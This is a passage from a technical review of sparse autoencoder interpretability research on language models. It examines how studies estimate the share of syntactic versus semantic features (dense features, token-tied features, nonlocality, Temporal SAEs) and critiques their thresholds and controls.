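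Some of this overlap comes from features that respond to words instead of grammar. "After" is an adposition in "after lunch" and a subordinating conjunction in "after we left", and the feature groups for these two tags often fire together. Bondielli and colleagues also warn that a small group need not represent an abstract category. If a category has only a few words, as coordinating conjunctions do, a few features that each respond to a particular word can cover it. Verbs are a more promising candidate for an abstract category, because there are thousands of them and yet one feature has by far the largest weight in the verb classifier. The classifiers for adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns have no comparable feature.

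The researchers also wrote simple sentences such as "I see the dog", "There is a loyal dog" and "I walk", using 160 nouns and 20 verbs. They predicted a tag for a word whenever any feature in that tag's group fired. Recall averaged 0.94, but precision was only 0.19, so each word got nearly five predicted tags on average.

Word position explains part of the low precision. Some of the selected features fire on the first word of a text, whatever its part of speech. In a sentence like "I saw the cute cat", they fire on "I" and look like pronoun features. When the researchers put "1." at the start, these features fired on the number instead. Short test sentences make the problem worse because the first word makes up a large part of them (half, in "I walk").

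The cause may be related to a very strong signal that many models carry at the start of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this signal in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model used here. In a middle layer, a single direction accounted for 97% of the activations' variance, but only 3% when they left out the first position. In their SAE, 62 features helped to reconstruct this direction, and these fired almost exclusively at that position. However, the first position in their experiments holds a special marker before the first word, and they didn't study the dictionary that Bondielli and colleagues used, so the connection is only a possibility.

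### Dense features in Gemma-2-2B

A single feature that fired on every noun in the treebank would be active on 16.5% of the words, above the 10% threshold that Sun and colleagues used for dense features in Gemma-2-2B. Dense features are therefore a natural place to look for broad grammatical categories.

Dense features seem to come from the model's activations, although researchers had suspected that they were a by-product of SAE training. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the directions of the dense features from the model's activations at layer 25 and training a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before.

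They sorted the dense features into six classes, using automatic tests with somewhat arbitrary thresholds.

| Class | What the feature follows | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with the distance stronger than 0.4 |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to other words | Score above 0.75 for predicting when the feature fires (0.5 is chance) |
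| Context-binding | An idea that is prominent in the current text | Over 75% of the changes under steering go in the expected direction |
| Nullspace | A part of the residual stream with little direct effect on the next token | Over 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in that part |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it raises or lowers most start with the same character |
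| Principal component | The direction in which the activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

Of the six, only the meaningful-word class is close to being syntactic. Its best features score about 0.8. A feature would get that score if, for example, 80% of the tokens it fires on were meaningful words and 80% of the tokens it doesn't fire on were not. The class is also very broad, since its five parts of speech make up 44% of the training text that Bondielli and colleagues used. Words outside the class, such as "the" and "of", are mostly very common, so a feature that tracked how rare a word is would probably pass the test too. Testing the features on common nouns like "time" and rare prepositions like "notwithstanding" would help distinguish the two explanations.

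Position features follow the layout of a text rather than its grammar, but the two can be hard to separate. English sentences often begin with a pronoun or a determiner, so a feature that fires at the start of a sentence will help a classifier recognise both parts of speech. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model constantly tracks position because it is always relevant to prediction. For example, a full stop becomes more likely as a sentence gets longer.

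Context-binding features don't have a fixed meaning either. In one text, a pair of them in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened each feature while the model wrote and asked a second model which feature's examples the new text resembled. The second model was undecided in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. A label based on examples from many texts would therefore not describe what the feature does in any one of them.

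### How the dense features change with depth

Some of layers 0 to 4 have more features just above the 10% threshold, and most of the extra ones relate to parts of speech. Features that track position in the sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. Context-binding features are typical of the middle layers. The number of dense features rises again in the last two layers, as the model prepares its output. At layer 25, the alphabet and nullspace classes account for up to 60% of the dense features.

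In Llama-3-8B, about 500 features could tell the tags apart at layers 2, 15 and 30 alike. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the disappearance of dense grammatical features, because a model can keep the information by spreading it over many rarer ones. Distinctiveness in Llama was lowest at layer 2, at 0.15, compared with 0.32 at layer 15, which would fit with broad features in the early layers that respond to several parts of speech. The two studies used different models and dictionaries, though, so this is a guess.

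Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features. The number of dense features is also an uncertain guide to how many distinctions the model makes, because many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so representing both ends of one scale takes two features. In one pair in layer 2, one feature fires on meaningful words, while the other fires on proper nouns and on words like "the" and "in". The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* adds that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same space of dense directions but divide it into different features.

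### Few entries, many firings

The roughly 105 dense features at layer 25 make up only 0.6% of the 16,384 features in the dictionary, but more than ten of them are active on an average token. The SAE collection that Sun and colleagues studied includes versions of differing sparsity, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used those with about 100 active features per token. At that level, the dense features account for over a tenth of all firings. If they fired on 25% of tokens on average, they would account for about 26%.

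Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explain why training allows this. The SAEs for Gemma-2 have a penalty on the number of active features, and the average of that number is simply the sum of the features' firing rates:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number active}\big] = \sum_{i} p_i$$

One feature that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to the penalty, the same as 100 features that each fire on 0.5% of tokens add together. Training therefore doesn't select against the dense feature if it helps with reconstruction.

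Smith and colleagues make a similar point about measuring how interpretable a dictionary is. They imagine an SAE in which nearly every feature fires on one pair of words, while a few incomprehensible features do all the reconstruction. The average feature would be easy to interpret, but someone looking at the features active on a real text would keep finding the incomprehensible ones. They recommend weighting each feature by how often it fires, as the share of firings does.

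They also tried to eliminate dense features by changing the penalty to something like

$$\sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the rate at which the extra term becomes important. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the feature that fires on half of all tokens now costs 3.0, while the 100 rare features together cost only 0.53. This removed most dense features and made the reconstruction slightly worse. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used a strong penalty of this kind in SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models and found that it could eliminate every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

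Such a penalty could change the share of syntactic features without changing the language model. If no feature may fire on more than 10% of tokens, the SAE needs at least two features to cover all the nouns in text like the treebank. If it divides the nouns by topic, as the SAE for Pythia-70M did with plurals, none of the resulting features is syntactic in the strict sense. Smith and colleagues raise the same concern about dense features in general. Some may represent something real that nobody has yet interpreted, and the penalty may just split them into rarer features that are equally hard to understand.

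## Features tied to particular words and tokens

Penalizing dense features pushes a dictionary towards narrower ones, and the narrowest respond to a single word. Researchers can look for such features without running text through the model, since the weights show which tokens a feature is tied to.

### Reading a feature from its weights

Liu and Deng give each feature two scores for every token in the vocabulary. For the recognise score, they compare the token's lookup vector with the direction the feature reads. For the push score, they compare the vector that scores the token as a possible next token with the direction the feature writes.

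To compute the push scores, they first rescale the writing direction the way the model rescales its last vector before scoring tokens. The model's rescaling depends on the whole vector, so applying it to a single feature is an approximation.

In an invented example, a model represents each token with three numbers and, like Gemma, uses the same vectors to look up input tokens and score possible next tokens. The table leaves out the rescaling.

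| | "key" (0, 1, 0) | "keys" (1, 1, 0) | "dogs" (1, 0, 0) | "is" (0, 0, 1) | "are" (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word feature reads (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word feature writes (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement feature reads (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Agreement feature writes (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A feature for the word "key" has "key" and "keys" at the top of both the list of tokens that activate it and the list of tokens it promotes. An agreement feature activates on plural nouns and promotes "are". A search for features whose top input and output tokens resemble each other would find the word feature and probably miss the agreement feature.

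Even a simple feature may need to read and write in different directions. Suppose that one feature writes (1, 0) and another writes (0.8, 0.6). If the first also read along (1, 0), it would respond whenever the other was active. It can avoid this by reading along (0.6, −0.8), which is perpendicular to (0.8, 0.6), but its reading and writing directions then have a cosine similarity of only 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean similarity of 0.57 in one SAE, with lower values for features that had close neighbours. Liu and Deng found a mean of about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B, falling to 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values in Llama-3.1-8B.

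The two lists leave out the processing between input and output. The recognition scores don't include the context that earlier layers add, so they can't show that a feature responds to "deer" only when the word is plural. The push scores don't include what later layers do with the feature.

### An estimate of about a quarter

To count features, Liu and Deng take the tokens with the highest scores in a list and apply three measures. The first is similarity of spelling among the top ten, averaged over all pairs:

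$$1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer token}}$$

The edit distance is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one token into the other. They also average the cosine similarity between the ten tokens' vectors, which shows whether the model represents them as related. Finally, they convert the 100 highest scores into probabilities $p_t$ and calculate the entropy:

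$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Low entropy means a few tokens dominate, and $e^H$ is roughly the number of tokens that share the effect. A feature passes if its entropy is low enough and its top tokens are similar enough on both similarity measures.

None of the three measures has a natural cut-off. After inspecting features by hand, Liu and Deng set each cut-off for the push list at the median of one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. They applied the same cut-offs to every other layer. For the recognition list, they used an early layer instead. They also repeated the count with looser and stricter cut-offs. The table gives the percentage of features that meet all three cut-offs, averaged over layers.

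| Model | List | Looser (25th percentile) | Median | Stricter (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Push | 50.4% | 24.0% | 9.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Push | 50.5% | 25.6% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Push | 33.4% | 20.8% | 6.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Recognise | 48.8% | 24.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Recognise | 44.9% | 25.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recognise | 12.5% | 8.9% | 3.2% |

In both Gemma models, the share for each list is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again near the output. The lists are similar because Gemma uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and predict output tokens, and its features read and write in similar directions. Some early features may therefore seem to promote a token mainly because they activate on it.

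Llama has separate vectors for looking up and scoring tokens, and the tokens its features respond to differ from the tokens they promote. The share of features that promote a coherent cluster of tokens starts near zero and rises above 50% at the last layer. The share that respond to one starts very high and falls almost to zero after the first third of the model. Llama's token features therefore shift from recognising the input to predicting the output, and the U-shape in Gemma could easily hide such a shift.

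### How the cut-offs shape the estimate

At the layer used to set the cut-offs, half of the features pass each test by construction. No more than 50% can pass all three, and if the measures were independent, the share would be 0.5³, or 12.5%. (Llama can exceed 50% at its last layer because its cut-offs come from layer 20.)

The measures are in fact correlated. In Gemma-2-9B, the average rank correlations between them lie between 0.53 and 0.69. If they behave roughly like normal variables with the same correlation $\rho$ between each pair, the share that passes all three medians is

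$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{3}{4\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

which comes to between 26% and 31%. The published average over layers is 25.6%. A result of about a quarter is therefore close to what the median rule would produce in any dictionary where the measures were this strongly correlated, whatever its features responded to.

The cut-offs also vary in strictness between models. For the push list, the entropy limit is 0.61 in Gemma-2-2B, which corresponds to an effect on about two tokens, and 2.91 in Llama, which corresponds to about 18. The limit for Gemma-2-2B's recognition list is 4.6048, just below the maximum of 4.6052 for 100 tokens, so a feature can pass with scores spread almost evenly over all 100.

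The pattern across layers is more robust. For the push list, looser and stricter cut-offs hardly changed the ranking of layers by share, which had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking at the original cut-off. For the recognition list, the lowest rank correlation was 0.72.

### Coherent clusters and meaning

Liu and Deng use "semantic" for features that pass the test, but the test checks for a coherent cluster of tokens. One feature that passed in Gemma-2-9B promotes "ex", "EX", "exh" and "exc", which share letters but no meaning. Another promotes "your", "Your", "yours" and equivalents in other languages. These share a meaning, but "your" is also a grammatical word.

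A feature for a grammatical pattern, such as one that favours singular verbs, could also pass the spelling test, though it might fail the others. The verbs "is", "does" and "has" have an average spelling similarity of 0.28 because all three end in "s", and the cut-off in Gemma-2-2B is only 0.16. The 24% may therefore include some syntactic features. The remaining 76% can't be read as the share of features that are syntactic, because it contains every feature without a coherent cluster, whether the feature follows grammar, position, a broad topic or nothing recognisable.

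As a check, Liu and Deng showed another language model the top five tokens of each sampled feature and asked whether they expressed one coherent meaning. The model's answers agreed well with the three-part test (chance-corrected score 0.83). But its instructions classed common words such as "the", "and" and "a" as incoherent, so it would usually have rejected a feature for determiners. The sample also included only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three. By the same rough calculation as before, that would exclude about 40% of the features at the layer used to set the cut-offs.

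### Removing the features that pass

Liu and Deng could only predict a feature's effect from the weights, so they also ablated 100 passing features in each of eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama. For each feature, they cut off a text at the token where the feature fires most strongly, then measured how much ablation changed the model's score for the feature's top token as the next token. As a control, they used a feature that failed all three tests, fired at the same position, and had a writing direction of nearly the same length.

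The median change ranged by layer from 0.8 to 7.1 for the features that passed and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. A change of 1 multiplies a token's odds relative to an unaffected token by about 2.7. The features that passed had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. In Gemma, the effect grew from 0.8 at layer 20 to 7.1 at layer 40, so some late features strongly control the score of a particular token.

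The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The researchers measured the effect on a token chosen because the tested feature promotes it, and there was no reason to expect the control to affect that token. They also measured the change in the probabilities of all tokens, which avoids this problem, and again found a much larger effect for the features that passed. But in both comparisons the tested feature was at its strongest, while the control was merely active. Removing a weakly active control changes little, even if its writing direction is just as long, so a better control would also match the tested feature's activation.

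### Features that direct attention

Some features matter because they change where the next layer attends, for example by helping an attention head at "cabinet" to find "keys". The head computes a query at the current token and a "key" at each earlier one (a technical term, unrelated to the keys in the example), then attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. In a second experiment, Liu and Deng calculated how each feature would affect this match in the next layer. For features $i$ and $j$, the score in one head is

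$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key that the head would compute from each feature's writing direction alone, and $d$ is the length of those vectors. They converted the scores into simulated attention, in which each feature divides a total of 1 among all the features in the dictionary.

A feature counts as a query specialist if it gives more than 95% of its attention to ten features in at least one head. It counts as a key hub if the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

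| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These percentages also depend on the thresholds. Lowering the 95% requirement to 50% raises the share of query specialists in Gemma-2-2B to 59.3%. The simulation also includes the entire dictionary as candidates for each feature, although only a small fraction of the features are active in a real text. Liu and Deng suggest that this may be one reason for Llama's low figures, because its dictionary is twice as large.

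The ablations support the predicted roles. Removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern more than removing its control in 93% to 100% of pairs, and the change was typically about 100 times as large. Removing a key hub had a larger effect than removing its control in 88% to 98% of pairs, but the absolute effect was small. The average attention from later tokens to the hub's position typically changed by no more than 0.003.

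In most layers of the Gemma models, features with a coherent token cluster were less involved in attention than the others. The same was true of features that promote particular tokens in Llama's later layers, but in its early layers, features that recognise tokens could be more involved than the rest. Looking only at features' top tokens will therefore tend to miss many of the features that direct attention. Some of these may be grammatical, like the relative-clause features in Pythia-70M that help carry a subject's number to the verb. Liu and Deng did not sort these features by what makes them fire, so their experiment can't show how many respond to grammar and how many to names, topics or positions.

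### Features for a single word

A much stricter definition gives a much smaller share. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for features dominated by one word and its variants. They used each feature's 20 strongest activations. Purity is the fraction of these that fall on the same word, and the gap compares the highest activation, $v_1$, with the next highest, $v_2$:

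$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

A feature passes if its purity is at least 0.6, its gap is at least 0.3, and its token starts a new word. Cho and colleagues report shares of 1.48% for GPT-2 Small, 0.47% for Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% for Gemma-2-9B. However, the GPT-2 share is the number of passing features across all 12 layers divided by the size of one layer's dictionary, so the table also gives their share of all 294,912 features.

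| Minimum gap and purity | Must start a word | Features in GPT-2 | Published share | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 and 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

If the Gemma figures come from the same kind of division, they fall to about 0.02% and 0.003%. The share also depends heavily on the layer. In GPT-2, 331 of the 364 features are in the first layer, where they make up 1.35% of the dictionary.

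The requirement that the token start a word removes over 90% of the features that pass the other two tests, so most of the excluded ones probably respond to pieces of words. The gap test can also exclude features that detect a word consistently. One feature that passed has a purity of 1, because all 20 of its strongest activations are on forms of "follow", and a gap of 0.40 between the top two. A feature that fired equally strongly on every form of "follow" would be a more consistent detector, but it would have a gap of 0 and fail. The count probably misses many real word features.

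This could also affect which words the test finds. Only 5.7% of the single-word features in GPT-2's first layer follow one of the thousand most common tokens, compared with 20.4% of the other features. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model handles very common words through context instead of giving them their own features. But a word like "the" occurs so often that the 20 strongest activations of a feature for it will probably be close together, so the feature would tend to fail the gap test.

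Cho and colleagues selected features for their ablations from the weights, by comparing writing directions with lookup vectors. This method selects at most the top 1% of features in each layer, so it can't measure how common such features are. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it selected between 0.92% and 0.99% of features in most of the SAE designs they compared. They concluded that the choice of activation function hardly affects the share, but the 1% limit could also explain why the shares are so similar.

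Function words such as "the" and "of" accounted for only 4.6% of the 26,594 features selected this way, and content nouns for 52%. But ablating a function-word feature lowered the model's score for that word by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.06 for a content noun. Function-word features may therefore matter more to the output than one would expect from their small share of the total.

However, the score is for the word as the next token. If a feature fires because the model has just read "follow", the test measures whether the feature makes the model more likely to write "follow" again, which is a poor way to test a feature that recognises input. This may be why ablation had little effect in Gemma-2-2B's early layers. It lowered the score by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the model and 0.26 in the last quarter. In Llama, the effect did not grow in this way, and it was largest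 in layer 1. Results for one word can also vary between dictionaries for the same model. Ablating a feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the score by 0.38 in one dictionary and 2.72 in another.

### How semantic regexes would record "any preposition"

The semantic regexes of Boggust and colleagues describe features in terms of strings, words and conceptual fields. They have no component for parts of speech, so a feature that fires on every preposition could be described in more than one of these ways.

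| Description of the feature | How it would count |
|---|---|
| A field called "preposition" | As the most abstract type, together with fields such as colours |
| The exact strings "of" or "in" or "on", and so on | As a complex combination of low-level components |
| The exact string "of" | As the simplest type, together with features for one token |

The instructions to the model that writes the descriptions make the first and third more likely. They tell it to look for an exact phrase, then for forms of one word, then for words with related meanings, and to use as few components as possible. The model receives only the feature's ten strongest examples. If a preposition feature fires on every preposition but most strongly on "of", all ten may contain "of", and the description will be too narrow.

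Boggust and colleagues already use fields for properties of form. One worked example in their scoring prompts describes a feature as the exact string "of" followed by a field called "Capitalized Word". Another feature they mention fires on "by", "last", "then", an opening bracket and an arrow. Its description lists these strings in a context called "syntax", and they treat it as an example of a feature that mixes several concepts. The word "syntax" therefore appears in the descriptions, but not as a category that anyone could count reliably.

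Longer patterns raise the same problem. A feature for the passive could appear as any form of "be" followed by a field called "past participle", which would make grammar look complex. A feature for verbs ending in "-ing" could appear as the exact string "ing", since a string may be part of a word, and grammar would then look like spelling.

The descriptions of 1,000 features per layer had more fields and more components in later layers, and fewer consisted of a single component. Boggust and colleagues reasonably conclude that features become more complex with depth, but some of that complexity could come from constructions such as the passive.

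The descriptions could help to settle this. The project's results page, also from Boggust and colleagues, lists 25,990 descriptions for the smaller of two Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, nearly the full 1,000 for each of its 26 layers. Someone could go through the fields and separate names like "preposition" or "past-tense verb" from names like "colour" or "musician", then look for grammatical patterns among the combinations. With 1,000 features in a layer, an estimated share of 25% would have a margin of error under 3 percentage points.

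Errors in the descriptions would be a bigger problem than sampling error. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and tested the descriptions. When it used the Gemma descriptions to decide which texts activate a feature, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The better of two methods using ordinary language reached 86%. In a small test on GPT-2, the researchers described the same features repeatedly from different examples and got identical descriptions only 33.6% of the time. Many of the differences may be harmless, such as a change in capitalization, but a recount would have to check how often a feature's classification changes between exact string, word and field when the examples change.

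## Short-range features and the role of the training method

A feature for the string "of" may need only a single token, while a feature for contract law may need a whole paragraph. If syntactic features always needed little text and semantic features always needed a lot, researchers could separate them by how much text each one needs, without reading any labels. Bhalla and colleagues designed a new kind of SAE around roughly this assumption. They also attribute the shallow features of existing SAEs to the way researchers train them. If they are right, the share of syntactic features depends on the SAE as well as on the language model.

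### Two meanings of "local"

Bhalla and colleagues expect a feature for plant biology to stay active throughout the sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", and a feature for plural nouns to fire only on words like "plants". They support this with a 2004 model of text by Griffiths and colleagues, in which the grammatical class of each word depends on the class of the word before it, and one class draws its words from the topics of the document. This model was designed with short-range grammar, so it is more an illustration of the assumption that grammatical features are short-range than evidence for it.

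Grammatical agreement can depend on a distant word. In "The keys that the woman in the red coat lost are", the verb comes nine words after the noun that determines its form. A grammatical feature can also stay active for a long time, like the one in Pythia-70M that fires across the whole clause after a plural subject. Conversely, meaning can be local. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) point out in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* that two features might both have a label about beauty, although one fires on the word itself and the other fires when the text describes a beautiful scene.

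Part of the trouble is that "local" can refer to how long a feature stays on or to how much earlier text its activation depends on. These invented examples show that a feature can be local in one sense but not the other.

| | Fires on a few tokens | Stays on for a long stretch |
|---|---|---|
| **Depends on little text** | The word "beauty" | Cyrillic letters, in a Russian text |
| **Depends on a lot of text** | A plural verb is due, at the end of a long clause | The story is about a betrayal |

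The new SAE assumes something about how long features stay on. According to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), even this assumption has exceptions, because features for concepts often fire at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly.

### Measuring how much text a feature depends on

Lin and colleagues measure the other property, the dependence on earlier text, and call it nonlocality. To calculate it for one feature, they collect the 32 passages in which the feature fires most strongly and keep the 128 tokens that end where it fires. At each position $t$ in a passage, they work out how much a tiny change in the lookup vector $e_t$ would change the feature's activation $f$ at the last token. The influence of that position is the squared length of the gradient:

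$$J_t = \left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_t}\right\|^2$$

Dividing each influence by the total turns them into fractions that add up to 1:

$$p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_{t'} J_{t'}}$$

The nonlocality for the passage is the entropy of these fractions, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The feature's nonlocality is the average of $H$ over its passages.

| How the influence is distributed | Calculation | Nonlocality |
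|---|---|---|
| One token has all of it | log₂ 1 | 0 bits |
| Eight tokens share it equally | log₂ 8 | 3 bits |
| 32 tokens share it equally | log₂ 32 | 5 bits |
| One token has half, and 32 others share the rest equally | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 | 3.5 bits |

A score of $H$ bits corresponds to $2^H$ equally influential tokens, so the maximum for 128 tokens is 7 bits. Because the gradients are squared, a token with twice the gradient of another gets four times the influence, and the strongest positions dominate.

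Here are the scores of some features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with their automatic labels slightly shortened.

| Label | Nonlocality (bits) | Equivalent number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People named Robert | 0.98 | 2 |
| Conditional language indicating possibility | 1.4 | 3 |
| Possessive forms and statements of ownership | 2.2 | 4 |
| Words that introduce relative clauses | 3.2 | 9 |
| Conjunctions and relative clauses | 4.3 | 19 |
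| Specific individuals or names | 4.8 | 27 |
| Conditional language and uncertainty | 5.0 | 32 |

The grammatical labels are in the middle of this list, and a feature for a name has the lowest score. Two features with almost the same label, about conditional language, are near opposite ends. One may respond to a few words like "if" and "could" and the other to the tone of a whole passage, a difference their labels don't show.

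Average nonlocality in Gemma-2-2B rises through the first half of the model and levels off at around layers 13 to 16. Models from the Llama and Qwen families show the same pattern. Lin and colleagues found a broadly similar curve when they applied the measure to the residual stream itself. Each attention layer can bring in information from more tokens, so features of any kind will tend to depend on more text in later layers. The trend therefore doesn't establish a shift from grammar to meaning, and Lin and colleagues call it suggestive but not conclusive.

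The nonlocality measure is fairly stable across types of text. When 2,000 Gemma features were ranked by nonlocality on encyclopedia articles, maths problems and code, the rankings correlated at 0.71 to 0.92. In Llama-3-8B, though, the correlations averaged only 0.40 to 0.61, depending on the layer.

### Breadth is not grammar

To check whether nonlocality tracks abstractness, Lin and colleagues compared it with two existing tests on about 100 features that fire more on reasoning than on other text. Inserting the tokens most associated with a feature into unrelated passages activated high-nonlocality features less, with rank correlations of −0.39 to −0.46. In random pairs of one token-driven and one context-dependent feature, the context-dependent feature had the higher nonlocality 73 to 84% of the time. High-nonlocality features were also somewhat more stable when the passages were paraphrased,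 but the correlation was only 0.27.

These relationships are moderate, and the groups overlap a lot. At layer 12 of the model tested, a version of Llama trained for reasoning, the averages were 4.19 bits for token-driven features and 4.71 for context-dependent ones. Nonlocality is therefore better for comparing groups of features than for classifying a single one. Neither test separates grammar from meaning, because both only distinguish token-driven features from context-dependent ones. For example, a feature for the passive that worked with any verb could be classed as context-dependent.

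The formula also ignores distance. Suppose a feature for "a plural verb is due" depended only on "keys", nine words back. All the influence would fall on one token, so its nonlocality would be 0 bits, the same as for a feature that recognises the current word. (In practice, some influence would probably go to words that mark the start and end of the clause.) Nonlocality measures how widely influence spreads, so a feature for long-distance agreement can score low and one for the general topic can score high. Counting the features below a cut-off of, say, 3 bits would therefore give the share that are narrow rather than the share that are syntactic.

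### An SAE that rewards steady features

In a Temporal SAE, the kind that Bhalla and colleagues introduced, the first 20% of the features form a high-level group. Training requires this group to reconstruct the activations as well as it can on its own, and the whole dictionary to reconstruct them together. An extra term in the loss encourages the high-level group to stay steady. If $z_t^{(i)}$ stands for the activations of the group at token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ for cosine similarity, the term is

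$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

plus a mirror-image version that starts from the earlier token. It is small when the activations at a token resemble those at the previous token of the same text more than those from the other texts in the batch.

Suppose a batch contains two pairs of neighbouring tokens, one from a biology text and one from a contract. If the biology token has a similarity of 0.8 with its neighbour and 0.1 with the earlier token from the contract, its loss is −ln(2.23 / (2.23 + 1.11)) = 0.40. If both similarities are 0.8, its loss rises to ln 2 = 0.69, so the high-level features can't lower the loss just by staying on everywhere.

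The formula rewards whatever is steady within a text and different between texts, without referring to meaning. It therefore rewards the topic, but also the language, the level of formality and the past tense of a story.

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs with about 16,000 features on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They then took tokens from exam questions and trained probes on the features to predict each token's part of speech, which question it came from, and the subject of the exam. The subject and the question were much easier to predict with Temporal SAEs than with two standard kinds of SAE, with little or no loss for part of speech. On Gemma, the Temporal SAE captured 75% of the variance in the activations, and the standard SAEs captured 75% and 76%. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct the same activations about equally well but differ in how easily a probe can predict the subject,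 so we can't use reconstruction quality to decide which mix of features is right.

### The 20/80 split

The table shows how variations on the design changed probe accuracy on Pythia-160M, in percentage points, when each probe could use five features.

| Change to the Temporal SAE | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level group of 10% | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| High-level group of 50% | +2 | +9 | −8 |
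| Compare with a random earlier token, not the previous one | −2 | +11 | −10 |
| Penalise changes between neighbours, without the contrast with other texts | −7 | −10 | +1 |

In the same language model, making the high-level group larger or comparing tokens that were further apart improved recognition of the question but worsened recognition of parts of speech.

The researchers chose the 20% before training, so it isn't a finding that 20% of features are semantic and 80% syntactic. The groups also don't divide that neatly. In the main text, Bhalla and colleagues describe the low-level features as more syntactic because plots show them clustering more clearly by part of speech, but their appendix reports that probes found syntactic information equally in both groups. The features they used for steering include "vaccines" (number 10,213), "smells and scents" (8,147) and "psychological concepts"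 (4,694). If the numbering follows the order in the paper, where the high-level group comes first, all three are among the low-level 80%.

Later work casts further doubt on the division. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own Temporal SAEs and found that the signals of the two groups didn't clearly differ in how long they lasted. The original paper measured smoothness by the size of the largest jumps between neighbouring tokens. In Pythia-160M, it found smaller jumps in the high-level group than in the low-level group (0.09 against 0.17), but the replication found larger ones (0.18 against 0.11). For Gemma, both papers report 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the low-level group.

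### Temporal features on safety data

Bhalla and colleagues also used the Temporal SAE to study a dataset from Anthropic in which people compared two chatbot replies and chose the less harmful one. They averaged each feature's activation over each reply, then subtracted the average for the chosen replies from the average for the rejected ones. Features with labels such as "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions" had some of the largest differences. A standard SAE gave less relevant results, including a feature for bicycle components.

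The top 15 temporal features also included "transition words and phrases", "legal and formal language", "phone numbers" and "the word the". Some of these looked irrelevant at first but led to the discovery that rejected replies were longer, averaging 49 tokens against 38 for preferred ones. When a harmful reply was paired with an unhelpful one, labellers tended to prefer the unhelpful reply, which was often a single short sentence. A model trained on these preferences could learn that short answers are safer.

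So features for form can help show what distinguishes two sets of texts. The case study is weaker evidence that Temporal SAEs contain a larger share of semantic features, because it compares selected labels rather than counting the relevant features in each dictionary, and its list still contains a feature for "the".

### Letting each feature learn how long to last

Luo and colleagues avoid choosing a split in advance. In their SAE, a feature has an ordinary activation $a_t$ at token $t$ and a state $m_t$ that carries over from one token to the next. At each token, the state moves part of the way towards the new activation:

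$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda)\,(a_t - m_{t-1})$$

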